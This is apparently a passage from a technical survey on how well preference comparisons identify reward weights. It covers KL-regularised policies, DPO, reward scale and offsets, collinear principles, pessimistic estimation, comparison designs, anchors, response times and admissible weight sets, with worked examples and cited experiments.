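Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, which is typically the same model before this stage of training. For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces response y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy. The *KL-regularised policy* maximises

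Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + τ log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

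τ log Z − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)].

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is another KL divergence, which is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. Its odds between two responses are

π*(y₁)/π*(y₀) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₀)] × exp((r₁ − r₀)/τ).

The reward affects the policy's odds between two responses only through their reward gap. Adding a prompt offset c(x) to the reward multiplies exp(r(y)/τ) by the same factor for every response, and the normalizer Z by that factor too, so the offset cancels. If τ = 1 and the reference probabilities are equal, the policy's odds equal the Bradley-Terry odds. A model with only two possible responses and a reward gap of 1.5 would then produce the better one 82% of the time, as often as raters choose it.

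*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this cancellation. As Liu and colleagues explain, DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + τ log Z. The term τ log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the gap between their rewards. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without training a reward model or estimating any offsets.

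The derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy too inflexible to do so. Even with unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO lowers the policy's expected reward. Learning the reward accurately and then optimising the same policy would raise it. DPO would also move the policy in the right direction if raters compared the first two responses with each other much more often than the other pairs. The mix of comparisons matters here for the same reason it affects a linear fit to non-linear preferences, except that the policy is misspecified instead of the reward.

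### Scale and regularisation

With τ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 1.5 gives odds of 4.5 to 1 for the better response. Doubling all the rewards raises the odds to 20 to 1, and doubling τ too brings them back to 4.5 to 1. Because the policy depends only on r/τ, not knowing the raters' precision is equivalent to not knowing τ. If one team fits its reward to careful raters and another to hurried raters with half the precision, and both use τ = 1, their policies produce the better response 82% and 68% of the time, the same rates at which their raters choose it. The second team could match the first by halving τ, but it would need to know that its raters were half as precise.

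A team can avoid this problem by setting a KL budget K instead of fixing τ. It then maximises expected reward over all policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Doubling the rewards does not change which of those policies is best, so the unknown precision no longer affects the choice of policy.

Neither approach helps if the rewards are in the right order but unevenly spaced. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same noiseless choices as rewards of 0, 1 and 10. Greedy choice and best-of-n also give the same results under both sets. But with τ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the KL-regularised policy produces the top response 67% of the time under the first set and 99.98% under the second. Raising τ to 5 for the second set restores the odds of the top response over the bottom one, but it reduces the odds of the middle response over the bottom one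 from 2.7 to 1.2.

The spacing between rewards also affects how quickly a policy learns. Razin and colleagues study policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model in small steps towards higher expected reward. They prove that training is slow when the reward has low variance across the responses the model is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −⅓. If all the gaps between rewards shrink by a factor of 10, the variance shrinks by a factor of 100 and this bound becomes about 4.6 times larger, other things being equal.

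To test the theory, the researchers treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One of their reward models ranked every pair of responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. They also trained ordinary reward models, the best of which ranked only 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly. Even after they put all the rewards on a common scale, the perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. This advantage was temporary, because with enough training on the less accurate models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In another experiment, which reward model led to the highest true reward depended on the language model being trained. A ranking that is sufficient for best-of-n therefore does not determine what a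 fixed amount of training will produce.

### Adding separately learned rewards

Developers sometimes learn one reward from comparisons of helpfulness and another from comparisons of harmlessness, then add the two. If the two groups of raters have different precision, the sum gives the two rewards the wrong relative weight. Suppose response 1 is better than response 0 by 1.2 units of helpfulness reward and worse by 1.5 units of harmlessness reward, so the total gap should be −0.3. If the helpfulness raters have a precision of 1 and the harmlessness raters a precision of ½, the fitted gaps are 1.2 and −0.75, which sum to 0.45. A greedy policy then chooses response 1 instead of response 0. In a KL-regularised policy with τ = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the probability of response 1 rises from 43% to 61%. Changing τ cannot correct this, because it does not change the sign of the total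 gap.

Even with equal precision, neither set of comparisons would show how many units of harmlessness the raters would give up for a unit of helpfulness, so the developer has to decide. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation sets this trade-off implicitly, according to how much each reward varies.

Prompt offsets do not change the policy when rewards are summed, because the sum of two offsets is another offset. They can change it under other rules. Suppose a developer scores each response by the lower of its two rewards, so that a high score on one principle cannot hide a failure on the other. If the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards are (2, 1) for one response and (0.5, 3) for another, the first response wins by 1 to 0.5. Subtracting 2 from both harmlessness rewards does not change how the responses compare on either principle, but the second response then wins by 0.5 to −1.

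### Absolute thresholds

A threshold has the same weakness. Latham and Moharrami study a policy that maximises the reward of a target population, minus a KL penalty, while guaranteeing a minimum average reward to a protected group. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the population and the group, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp((r₁(y) + λr₂(y))/τ),

where λ is zero if the policy already meets the minimum, and otherwise just large enough to meet it. Doubling both r₂ and the minimum halves λ and leaves the policy unchanged. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how r₁ trades off against r₂, but does need to state the minimum in the units of r₂ and relative to a known zero point.

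Comparisons within prompts do not determine that zero point. Suppose the group's reward is 1 for a careful answer and 0 for a blunt one, and the required average is 0.6. The policy must then give the careful answer at least 60% of the time. Adding 0.3 to both rewards lowers the requirement to 30%, and subtracting 0.5 makes it impossible to meet, although the group's choices are the same in all three cases. With many prompts, only the average offset matters, because the constraint applies to the average reward over all prompts.

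Latham and Moharrami point out that a requirement relative to the reference policy does not depend on the offsets. If the reference policy gives the careful answer half the time, an improvement of 0.1 requires the careful answer 60% of the time, whatever the offset. However, such a requirement guarantees only improvement, so a policy can meet it by improving on a poor reference policy and still serve the group badly. The margin also depends on the scale of the reward, unless the margin is zero and the policy only has to do no worse than the reference.

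### When the principles are collinear

If one response in every training pair beats the other by the same amount on helpfulness and harmlessness, the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) fit the choices equally well. But they can lead a reward-maximizing policy to choose different responses. If response A scores (3, −2) and response B scores (1, 1), the policy chooses A under the first weights, with a reward of 4 against 3, and B under the second, with a reward of 3 against −1.

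| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of A with τ = 1 and equal reference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 3 | 18% |
| (1, 2) | −1 | 3 | 2% |

The middle row is the minimum-norm fit. If the raters' true weights are (2, 1), this fit predicts every training choice as well as the true weights do, but it makes the policy favour B. A greedy policy would always pick A with the true weights and never with the other two weight vectors.

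A null direction v is harmless for all these uses, except absolute thresholds, if v·φ is the same for every response the policy could give to a prompt. Moving the weights along v then changes the reward of all those responses by the same amount. The example doesn't meet this condition, because v = (1, −1) and v·φ is 5 for A but 0 for B.

In practice, a language model could give almost any response, because it assigns some probability to almost any text. Under KL regularisation, a reward advantage of 13.8τ multiplies one response's probability relative to another's by a million, which is an advantage of only 1.4 if τ = 0.1. Best-of-n is more limited, since it can multiply the probability of any response by at most n.

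The table shows what each ambiguity does to a policy if the comparisons are within prompts.

| Ambiguity | Greedy choice or best-of-n | KL-regularised policy with fixed τ | Absolute minimum for a group | Minimum relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt offset | Harmless | Harmless | Can change the policy unless the offsets average zero | Harmless |
| Scale of all rewards | Harmless | Changes the policy unless τ changes too | Can change the policy unless τ and the minimum change too | Can change the policy unless τ and the margin change too |
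| Uneven spacing, same order | Harmless | Changes the policy | Can change the policy | Can change the policy |
| Scale of one of two rewards | Can change the policy if the rewards are added | Changes the policy if the rewards are added | Harmless for the group's reward if the minimum changes too | Harmless for the group's reward if the margin changes too |
| Null direction that separates possible responses | Can change the policy | Changes the policy | Can change the policy | Can change the policy |

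### Why optimisation may find the worst cases

Among responses with the same true reward, the one with the highest fitted reward is the one whose reward the fit overestimates most. Optimisation therefore favours errors in the policy's direction, and the largest errors tend to lie where the comparisons say least. If the fitted weights are w + v, the KL-regularised policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(w·φ/τ) exp(v·φ/τ).

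The last factor is entirely error, and it grows as τ falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar argument by dividing a learned reward into a true part and a spurious feature that happened to predict preferences in the training data. As the penalty weakens, the spurious feature can dominate the selection. In the paper's simple example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on the original data.

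Whether this happens depends on the responses the reference policy tends to produce. Suppose the principle scores of its responses to a prompt are normally distributed with covariance matrix C. Multiplying that distribution by exp(ŵ·φ/τ), where ŵ is the fitted weight vector, shifts the average scores by Cŵ/τ. The expected true reward therefore changes by wᵀCŵ/τ. The following gains assume true weights of (2, 1), unit variances and τ = 1.

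| Correlation of scores under the reference policy | Gain from the true weights (2, 1) | Gain from the wrong weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.80 | 8.75 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| −0.95 | 1.20 | −0.75 |

If the reference policy also produced the training pairs, the score differences within pairs have the same correlation as the scores of individual responses. Near-collinearity then makes the weights hard to estimate, but it also makes errors in them less harmful. In the first row, the wrong weights lose less than 1% of the gain. The loss becomes large when the comparisons come from one model and the policy starts from another, especially one whose helpful responses tend to be harmful. Strong optimisation could cause a similar loss even when the policy starts from the original model, if that model occasionally produces responses like A. Such responses would be extremely rare under a normal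 distribution with a correlation of 0.95. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparisons that cover the responses a model is likely to give after optimisation, including any styles, lengths and formats that were rare before.

How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of data. An influential study by Gao and colleagues in 2023 found that the true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and later falls, but it did not find a clear law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, of which a fraction p is relevant to a given prompt, and a KL budget of K, no policy can raise the expected true reward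 by more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. With 300 relevant comparisons, the bound stops rising once K reaches about 6.4, which is ln 600. Squaring the number of comparisons roughly doubles this logarithm, which raises the maximum gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true reward. Unlike the theoretical model, principle weights carry information from compared responses to new ones. This helps in directions the comparisons cover, but along a null direction the policy has no more information about new responses than the theoretical model assumes.

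### Pessimistic estimation

Zhu and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can lead to a bad policy, no matter how many comparisons raters make, if hardly any of the comparisons provide information about a weight that matters. Their example has four responses to one prompt and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
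| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Raters compare responses 1 and 2 in n − 1 comparisons, and responses 2 and 3 in the last. Only the last comparison gives information about the first weight. About 27% of the time, the rater prefers response 2 in that comparison, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is then positive. Greedy choice then picks response 1 or 2 instead of response 4, for a loss of at least 1. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, because the extra comparisons all measure the second weight.

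The remedy is to judge each response by the worst reward it could plausibly have. Zhu and colleagues build a confidence set around the fitted weights and choose the policy with the best worst-case value. For a single response this means maximising

ŵ·(φ − φ₀) − b√((φ − φ₀)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − φ₀)),

where φ₀ is a reference feature vector, b reflects the confidence level and the amount of data, and λ is a small regularisation term. The square root is large when a response differs from the reference in a direction that the comparisons rarely covered. If response 3 is the reference, the penalty for response 4 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas the penalties for responses 1 and 2 hardly shrink at all. The pessimistic policy's loss therefore tends to zero. The data do not have to cover every response for this to work, but they do have to cover the difference between the reference and the best response.

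A pessimistic method can choose a response without resolving the ambiguity, by defaulting to the reference when the comparisons don't determine which response is better. In the collinear example, suppose we know that neither weight is negative and that they sum to 3. The reward of A minus the reward of B could then be anything from −9 to 6. Since A could be worse than B by 9, and B could be worse than A by 6, the pessimistic choice is whichever of the two is the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, which is sensible if common responses are acceptable.

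They also think their analysis justifies penalties that keep a policy close to its starting point, since the exact method is hard to apply to neural networks. A KL penalty is less targeted than the exact method because it depends only on how far the policy's probabilities move. It penalizes a change that thousands of comparisons support as much as an equally large change that none support. Latham and Moharrami apply the more targeted approach to constraints. They calculate how wrong the protected group's estimated reward could be for a particular policy, and offer a conservative version of their algorithm that allows for this error when it checks the minimum.

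### Using a reward in a new environment

In sequential problems, a learned reward can be harmless in the setting where it was learned but misleading in another. Suppose a tutor's hint leads a student either to solve a problem, with a reward of 2, or to give up, with a reward of 0. If both outcomes are equally likely, the hint has an average reward of 1. Rewards of 12 for solving and −10 for giving up have the same average, so they explain the tutor's behaviour equally well, as do −10 for solving and 12 for giving up. If a new group of students solves the problem 60% of the time after a hint, the true average is 1.2. The first alternative gives 3.2, which greatly overstates the hint's value, and the second gives −1.2, which makes the hint look harmful.

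Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem has no limit. For any true reward and any two environments, one can choose any average reward in the second environment for each action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. Some reward function will produce all the chosen averages while keeping the original averages in the first environment. In the tutor's case, the rewards a and b for the two outcomes only have to satisfy 0.5a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.6a + 0.4b = L, which have a solution for any L. The theorem applies to all data that depend only on averages over outcomes, including the behaviour of an optimal or soft-optimal policy.

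The result requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, the hint has a single reward of 1, so no reward can be shifted between outcomes. But this assumption would fail for a tutor who cares whether the student solves the problem. Comparisons that show raters the outcome are a better safeguard, because they reveal the reward for each outcome separately.

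When a rater judges a single written response, they see the whole action and there is no uncertain next state, so the theorem does not apply. It becomes relevant when raters judge an agent's step, such as a decision to run a program, before anyone knows the result.

### Experiments with rewards that fit well

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the danger in three simulated robot tasks. They generated preferences from a known reward and trained a reward model for each task on 52,326 pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

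| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one, so poor policy training cannot explain the failures. In the feeding task, most training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the distance still to travel and the spoon's signed position relative to the mouth decreased together. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed value, and under optimisation the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. This closely resembles the A/B example, in which two features agree on the training pairs but differ once a policy optimises one of them. Removing irrelevant features from the model's input greatly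 improved the reaching policy, but throughout the study accuracy on new pairs poorly predicted a policy's success.

Where the comparisons don't determine the reward, the language model that a reward model is built on can influence it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama model families. They used reward to rank possible one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

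The wider comparison showed the same pattern. On average, the top 10 words for the Gemma-based models included 5 about relationships and none about individual achievement and freedom. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. The difference reappeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and it was hard to remove with more preference data. They traced it to the probabilities that the original language models assign to these words.

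Preference datasets presumably contain few comparisons between love and freedom, so the reward model's scores for such words depend largely on what it learned before preference training. The experiment scored words and did not train policies on the rewards, but a policy that optimises a reward moves towards the responses the reward ranks highest. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a related bias, in which reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. The bias remains when the reward models are grouped by the preference data used to train them.

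## Data and reporting methods that narrow the weights

The ambiguities in fitted weights have different causes, so no single kind of extra data removes them all.

| Ambiguity | Data that remove or reduce it | Data that leave it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Exact null direction | Pairs whose scores differ along that direction | More labels on the same kinds of pairs |
| Near-collinear principles | Pairs in which the principles conflict | None, but more ordinary pairs help only slowly |
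| Prompt offsets | Comparisons between prompts, or ratings against a fixed standard | Comparisons within prompts |
| Unknown rater precision | Ratings against a fixed standard, or response times | Choices alone |
| Noisy principle scores | Repeated scoring, or the raters' own labels for each principle | More overall choices |
| Raters with different weights | Several varied choices from each rater | One binary choice from each anonymous rater |

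In inverse reinforcement learning, observing behaviour in several environments plays a similar role.

### Pairs in which the principles conflict

Take the earlier near-collinear dataset, with 10,000 comparisons, unit variances and a correlation of 0.95. The eigenvalues of Σ are 1.95 along (1, 1), where the principles agree, and 0.05 along (1, −1), where they conflict. Now add 1,000 pairs with d = (1, −1). The new matrix is

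Σ = (10,000 × [[1, 0.95], [0.95, 1]] + 1,000 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]) / 11,000 = [[1, 0.77], [0.77, 1]].

Its smallest eigenvalue is 0.23, more than four times the old one. If choices are close to even, the standard error of the difference between the weights falls from 0.126 to 0.057. With true weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the chance of ranking the two principles in the wrong order falls from about one in five to about 4%. The researcher would need 40,000 more pairs of the original kind to get the same precision.

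If the original principles were exactly collinear, even 40,000 more pairs would add no information about the null direction v = (1, −1), because each would have v·d = 0. A single kind of conflict pair, judged often enough, would satisfy the rank condition.

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, prove similar results for a consumer who learns her own tastes from bundles of goods. Her estimates converge to the truth only if the smallest eigenvalue of the summed information matrix grows without limit. A bundle of length one along the weakest eigenvector raises that eigenvalue by one and leaves the others unchanged. Unless the designer already knows her errors, no other bundle of that length speeds up learning more in a single step. A different direction may then be the weakest, so the designer must recalculate after each step. Bundles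 that repeat the most common combination of goods slow learning the most. The analogy with preference data is imperfect because the consumer observes her utility with noise, whereas a rater reports only a choice.

### Optimal and active designs

Statisticians have several criteria for choosing a set of comparisons, and *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies some of them to reward models. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the Fisher information, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights. An A-optimal design minimises the sum of the weights' variances. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) explains that an E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information and so concentrates on the worst-informed direction. An E-optimal design suits a researcher who wants to compare the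 weights of two principles that usually agree.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz that connects the first criterion to predictions. Under a D-optimal design, the largest value of dᵀΣ⁻¹d over the available pairs equals the number of principles. For each pair, dᵀΣ⁻¹d is proportional to the variance of the predicted reward gap when the two options in each comparison are about equally likely to be chosen. If the available differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), splitting the comparisons equally makes Σ the identity matrix and gives a value of 2 for both. If 90% of the comparisons have d = (1, 1), the value for the conflict pair, (1, −1), is 10.

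Since near-even choices are the most informative, the best design also depends on the weights the researcher is trying to learn. With weights of (2, 1), raters split evenly at d = (1, −2), but 95% choose response 1 at d = (2, −1). With weights of (1, 2), they split evenly at d = (2, −1), but 95% choose response 2 at d = (1, −2). *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that classical work on Bradley-Terry designs found the same dependence. A practical solution is to collect comparisons in rounds. The first round uses Σ, which does not depend on the weights, to cover every direction. Later rounds use the fitted weights to find informative pairs.

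Jayasinghe and colleagues point out that choosing pairs in response to earlier answers makes the observations dependent and can bias the estimates. Their proof that the estimates still converge relies on picking some pairs at random. In their simulations, the best selection rule for recovering a ranking changed at the highest noise levels.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids correlated features by asking for preferences between imagined outcomes. Language models propose a few features for a task, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a pandemic lockdown, with a plausible range for each. The method draws outcomes uniformly from those ranges and compares only pairs that differ in at most two features. This restriction is meant to make the questions easier, although the paper offers this as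 a guess. Each answer then concerns a single trade-off, but chains of such pairs can still cover every direction in feature space.

In tests on lockdown rules, insulin dosing and traffic control, the method needed about as many preference labels as one that ranked real trajectories, or fewer. Results were mixed when a language model labelled the preferences from a realistic written description. For one insulin objective, the learned reward's ranking of trajectories correlated with the true ranking at 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly. For one traffic objective, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.27. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test human raters, who might struggle to judge outcomes that could never happen.

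Written responses are harder to design than imagined outcomes. A researcher can ask for an answer that is both concise and complete, but some requests have no answer that is both fully helpful and fully harmless. Describing a hypothetical response by its scores would avoid this problem, but raters would then be judging the description. If no realistic pair of responses separates two principles, the ambiguity does not matter for a policy, and the researcher can report the combination of weights that the data identify instead of the individual weights.

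### Ratings against a fixed standard

An *anchor* is a judgement of one response against a fixed standard, such as whether an answer is acceptable. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show what anchors add when some responses attract more disagreement than others. In their model, the utility of a response varies between occasions with mean r and standard deviation s. Raters choose response 1 over response 0 with probability

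Φ((r₁ − r₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to every r leaves this unchanged, as does multiplying every r and s by the same positive number.

Two anchors remove both ambiguities. Suppose the standards are "acceptable" and "good", at utilities τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ below τ₂. If a share qₖ of judgements put a response above standard k, let zₖ be the point at which Φ equals qₖ. Then zₖ = (r − τₖ)/s, and solving the two equations gives

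s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

With standards at 0 and 2, an answer that 84% of raters call acceptable and 50% call good has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so r = 2 and s = 2. If 98% had called it acceptable, r would still be 2 but s would be about 1. The derivation doesn't use comparisons, but adding them makes the estimates more precise.

In a simulation with 10,000 training examples, the two-anchor model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, while models trained only on preferences did not. It kept its advantage when up to 40% of the anchor labels were wrong. The tests on real datasets are weaker evidence because the anchor labels came from another reward model or from AI judges. On MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, anchors raised one model's accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The most helpful anchors there came from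 a reward model that scored 93.1%, so some of the gain may be knowledge copied from that model. Anchor labels from a model also tie the scale to that model's standards rather than the raters'.

Anchors fix the level and scale but do not directly change the ratio of the principle weights. They can also reveal prompt offsets if raters mean the same thing by "good" for a limerick as for an explanation of a tax rule.

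### Response times and rater agreement

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times carry information that choices lack. In the drift-diffusion model, a rater accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary at b or −b, and the evidence drifts towards the better response at a rate equal to the reward gap g. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that this becomes the Bradley-Terry model if one ignores the times. The log-odds of the choice are 2bg, so a more cautious rater, who has a larger b, looks more precise.

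Response times make it possible to separate caution from values. If a choice of response 1 counts as +1 and a choice of response 0 as −1, the average choice divided by the average response time equals g/b. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds on this ratio. Multiplying the ratio by the log-odds of choosing response 1 cancels b and gives 2g².

| Rater | Share choosing response 1 | Log-odds | Average time | Average choice ÷ average time | Implied gap g |
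|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (b = 1) | 82% | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hurried (b = ½) | 68% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

From the choices alone, the careful rater seems to care twice as much. The response times show that both raters have the same reward gap, if their evidence is equally noisy. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the same model to estimate the average gap across raters with different values. Anonymous binary choices cannot identify this average in general.

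ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, makes weaker assumptions. It ranks comparisons by apparent strength within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the stronger preferences. Such rankings can identify rewards up to a linear transformation without assuming a logistic curve. They can also help when raters make no mistakes. In the earlier noiseless example, choices at d = (1, −0.5) and d = (0, 1) showed only that w₁/w₂ was above 0.5. If the first preference is also the stronger one, then w₁ − 0.5w₂ is greater than w₂, so the ratio must be above 1.5.

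On MultiPref, ranking pairs by preference strength, measured by how far the four raters agreed, raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Using the raters' own statements of strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times did poorly. The raters also had to rate each principle and justify their answers, which may have obscured the link between response time and strength.

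The share of raters who prefer a response already estimates the choice probability, so under the Bradley-Terry model rater agreement adds no new kind of information, although using it well can reduce the amount of data needed. Low agreement may also reflect strong, opposing views rather than weak preferences. No measure of preference strength removes a null direction, because two sets of weights that give the same reward gaps also give the same strengths.

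### Labels for each principle

MultiPref's annotators said which response was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, and which they preferred overall. Per-principle labels like these provide the principle scores, or at least their signs, but not the weights. When a rater finds response 1 more helpful and response 0 more harmless, only their overall choice shows which matters more. If the data contain no such conflicts, the overall choices don't show this either.

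Results depend on whose labels the researcher uses. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, predicted overall preferences on MultiPref with a rule that needs no weights. The rule picks a response only if it is better on at least one principle and worse on none. It contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own labels, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three raters' labels. Labels from a single other rater did about as badly in a separate comparison, so averaging was not the cause.

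Raters may adjust their answers on each principle to fit an overall impression, which could explain some of the agreement with their own labels. Even so, the gap suggests that shared scores can misrepresent how an individual saw the responses, and this error would carry over into weights fitted to those scores.

### Admissible weight sets

If several weight vectors still fit, a researcher can report all of them instead of choosing one. Pan and colleagues define the *admissible weight set* as all weight vectors whose entries are non-negative, sum to one and satisfy any further linear constraints. These further constraints can come from stated limits, such as "harmlessness gets at least a quarter of the weight", or from observed preferences.

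The smallest and largest values of w·d over the set show whether it decides a comparison. Each value can be found by solving a linear program, which computers do quickly even with many principles. Every admissible weighting favours response 1 if the smallest value is above zero, and response 0 if the largest is below zero. Otherwise, the set does not decide the comparison.

Suppose helpfulness counts at least as much as harmlessness and at most three times as much, so its share a lies between 0.5 and 0.75. At d = (1, −0.5), w·d = 1.5a − 0.5 ranges from 0.25 to 0.625, so response 1 wins. At d = (1, −2), w·d = 3a − 2 ranges from −0.5 to 0.25, so the comparison is undecided. When they assume noiseless preferences, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same two programs to choose questions, looking for the pair with the widest range that includes both positive and negative values.

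Verdicts from AI judges often omit the assumptions about trade-offs that would justify them, so the resulting preference labels contain undeclared weights. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 400 presentations of response pairs with conflicting criteria and did not specify the trade-offs. It picked a winner in 176 of them, and 119 of those verdicts included no assumption that would justify the choice.

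Stakeholders who cannot state limits on the weights can answer questions instead. Pan and colleagues tested this with 80 MultiPref raters. They required every weight to be at least 0.01 and used up to four of each rater's earliest choices between conflicting responses as constraints. These 180 queries gave a non-empty set of weights for 78 raters, while no admissible weights could explain the other two raters' choices. On 4,847 later comparisons, the resulting sets of weights were enough to decide 110 that the rule without weights had left open, which raised coverage by 2.3 percentage points. Of the 106 added decisions where the rater had a strict preference, 16 (15.1%) were wrong, compared with 0.7% for the rule without weights. Allowing up to eight queries per rater added fewer decisions, with 16 errors out of 95.

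One likely reason is that the constraints treat each choice as free of error. A rater with weights of (2, 1) chooses response 1 only 62% of the time at d = (1, −1.5). If the rater chooses response 0 instead, the constraint limits a to at most 0.6, which excludes the true value of two thirds. Every remaining weighting then favours response 0 at d = (1, −1.7), although the rater's weights favour response 1. A non-empty set therefore shows only that the answers are consistent with some weighting, which may not be the rater's.

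When choices are noisy, it is safer to include all weights whose likelihood is close to the maximum. Like the set used in pessimistic estimation, this set is unbounded along a null direction unless the researcher sets a limit.

The width of the set can also be a policy choice. In HUMAINE, a dataset of human judgements on four criteria, Pan and colleagues let each criterion have between 20% and 40% of the weight. These limits decided 80.5% of comparisons, up from 78.0% without weights, but 3.9% of the added decisions were wrong, compared with 0.9% of the decisions made without weights.

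### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the choices. The choices carry no information along a null direction, so the posterior there reflects only the prior.

In the running example, unlimited comparisons at d = (1, −0.5) establish only that w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 1.5. If the two weights have independent normal priors with mean zero, the posterior for the harmlessness weight depends on the prior standard deviation as follows.

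| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean for harmlessness | 95% interval | Probability that the weight is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −2.4 to 1.2 | 25% |
| 10 | −0.6 | −18 to 17 | 47% |

The posterior mean is the minimum-norm solution from earlier, but the true weight is 1. A completely flat prior does not fix this, because the posterior is then flat along the null direction and is no longer a proper probability distribution.

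Jayasinghe and colleagues cite work showing that independent normal priors treat items symmetrically and do not depend on which items are in the list. Those are good reasons to use them for ranking essays. For principle weights, however, such a prior depends on the units of the scores, as a ridge penalty does. To check how much the data narrowed the weights, researchers can divide the posterior standard deviation by the prior standard deviation along each eigenvector of Σ. A ratio near 1 means that the data provided almost no information about that combination of weights. Repeating the analysis with a wider prior will also show this.

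### A worked report

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that helpfulness has twice the weight of harmlessness in a dataset. The dataset initially has 10,000 comparisons, all with d = (1, −0.5), and raters choose response 1 in 82% of them. The researcher then collects 500 more with d = (0, 1), and raters choose the more harmless response in 73% of those. Reports on the dataset before and after this addition could contain the following.

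| Item | First dataset | With 500 added comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Helpfulness from 0 to 4, harmlessness from 0 to 1 | Same |
| Noise convention | Logistic, precision set to 1 | Same |
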